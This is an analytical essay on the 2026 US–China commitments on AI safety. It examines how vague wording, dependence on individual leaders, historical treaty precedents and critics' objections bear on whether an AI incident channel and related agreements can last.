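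The disputes therefore do not always prevent agreement. Shen said that Chinese officials regard such "noises" as a natural part of the relationship. Both governments were also trying to preserve a trade truce during those months, which may have helped them agree on AI, and worsening trade relations could make agreement harder. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington to test the improvement in relations.

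The disputes may also have limited what the two sides agreed on. The September and November commitments all required little of either side, and none covered chips. A calmer relationship might have produced a definition of an AI incident, but officials were also dealing with soybeans, tariffs and export controls, so nobody outside the talks can be sure what held them back.

### Words that hide disagreement

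The agreements use terms that each government can read in its own way. The two governments have not defined an AI incident or "minimum guardrails", and Xi's "control" may be a stricter standard than Bessent's "involved". Diplomats often use such wording to get past a disagreement. It made these commitments easier to accept, but the governments will have more trouble applying them.

Vague wording also undermines verification, and better satellites would do little to solve this. Suppose inspectors would notice a certain act 60% of the time, but the two governments would agree that it broke the rules in only half of those cases. The chance of catching a violation would then be 30%, too low for a promise that needs a 40% chance of detection.

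Even a carefully drafted treaty can be interpreted in conflicting ways. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the treaty allowed it to develop and test space-based defences that used new technology. Moscow and several of the treaty's American negotiators disagreed, and the argument went on for years. The commitments on AI are far shorter than that treaty and deal with a technology that changes faster.

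Vague language has nevertheless supported some durable arrangements, including the basis for relations between Washington and Beijing. In their 1979 communiqué, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses a verb that can also mean "recognizes", which would be a much larger concession. The two governments have disagreed about Taiwan ever since, but they have kept diplomatic relations for more than 47 years.

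The communiqué lasted partly because nobody had to apply the disputed word within an hour. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons may last for the same reason. Officials using the incident channel would have to apply disputed words that quickly. Vagueness therefore explains the weakness of the channel better than it explains the weakness of the agreements as a whole.

### Promises that depend on leaders

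In Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", Ng reports. He meant it as a compliment, but it also describes a weakness, because agreements that depend on two leaders may not outlast them. Trump's term ends in January 2029. A president needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, so recent presidents have preferred commitments they can make alone, which a successor can also drop alone. Biden's second round of talks with China and his rule requiring American developers to report their safety tests were both lost this way.

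Trump's position also weakened when his party lost ground in the November 2026 midterm elections. This makes his promises less certain, though it need not make American policy friendlier to China, because both parties support tougher measures. Before the September summit, CNA's *Trump, Xi meet in Washington* (2026) reported that a key question for analysts was whether the meeting could help make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders.

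China's commitments depend even more on one person, Xi Jinping. They look more stable because he has led the country since 2012 and China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, but if he lost interest in AI talks, no parliament or court would make Chinese officials continue them. When he leaves office, other governments will have little experience of how his successor treats commitments that Xi made personally.

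Some policies, however, have survived a change of president. Biden began the chip controls, and Trump has loosened some but kept the core. In 2022, Biden's diplomats joined Britain and France in a promise on human control of nuclear weapons, which Trump's diplomats later repeated. A policy tends to last when officials in both parties see an American interest in it.

Routine also helps agreements last. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on how to avoid dangerous encounters at sea, and their officers met almost every year to discuss complaints. The arrangement outlived several presidents and the Soviet Union. Captains had a practical use for the rules, and the people who ran the meetings did not change with every election. The incident channel could become similarly routine. The SI Dialogue has less protection, because its best-known participants are a treasury secretary and a vice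 premier who could both be out of office in a few years.

### Whether to deal with China at all

Some critics would not mind if the agreements failed, because they think talking helps China. A country that is behind in AI can use a year of calm relations to catch up. AsiaOne quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a scholar in Taiwan, as saying that the three summits of 2026 had served Xi's goal, which was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". It also quotes Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, who argued that China had gained "additional strategic space", both on Taiwan and through an easing of the technology embargo, while the United States had gained nothing strategically.

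A related argument is that talks would slow the United States, which would lose its lead if its companies accepted tests and delays that Chinese companies evaded. Baker and colleagues cite reports that technology lobbyists have used this fear to oppose safety laws in Washington. They add that Chinese officials appear to have retreated from stricter proposals because they also feared falling behind.

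Events in 2026 give little support to the second argument. The United States extended its chip controls on the day of a summit, and there is no public evidence that the talks have delayed an American model. The argument about China's gains is stronger. But the main relaxation of chip controls came in January, months before the AI talks resumed, and Trump had suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade deal. China seems to have obtained these concessions without offering anything on AI safety. Outsiders cannot tell whether Washington held back other measures to keep the summits friendly.

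Supporters of dialogue also have limits on the deals they would accept. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, rejects any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety measures, and considers a wider bargain to end the competition neither realistic nor desirable. Refusing "chips for safety" makes practical sense because China would keep the chips even if it later abandoned the safety measures.

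Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, still wants the talks because a dangerous model can do harm outside the country that built it. American testing rules cannot protect an American bank from criminals using a Chinese model. He also thinks China has become a better partner since the failed session in Geneva. The Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to his company's.

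On this view, rivalry makes the talks more necessary. Companies and governments in a race have reasons to shorten tests and to interpret an accident as an attack. A formal warning line is most useful between countries that distrust each other, because friendly countries would probably contact each other anyway. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban missile crisis led the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate fairly quickly. It would be better for the United States and China to cooperate before an AI disaster.

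That argument shows why cooperation is needed, but not that China will cooperate. The critics are right to ask what the United States gives up in each meeting, which depends on the subject. Exchanging unpublished testing methods could help a Chinese laboratory improve its models. A working incident line would not give China chips or delay any American model, so people who distrust Beijing have little reason to oppose it.
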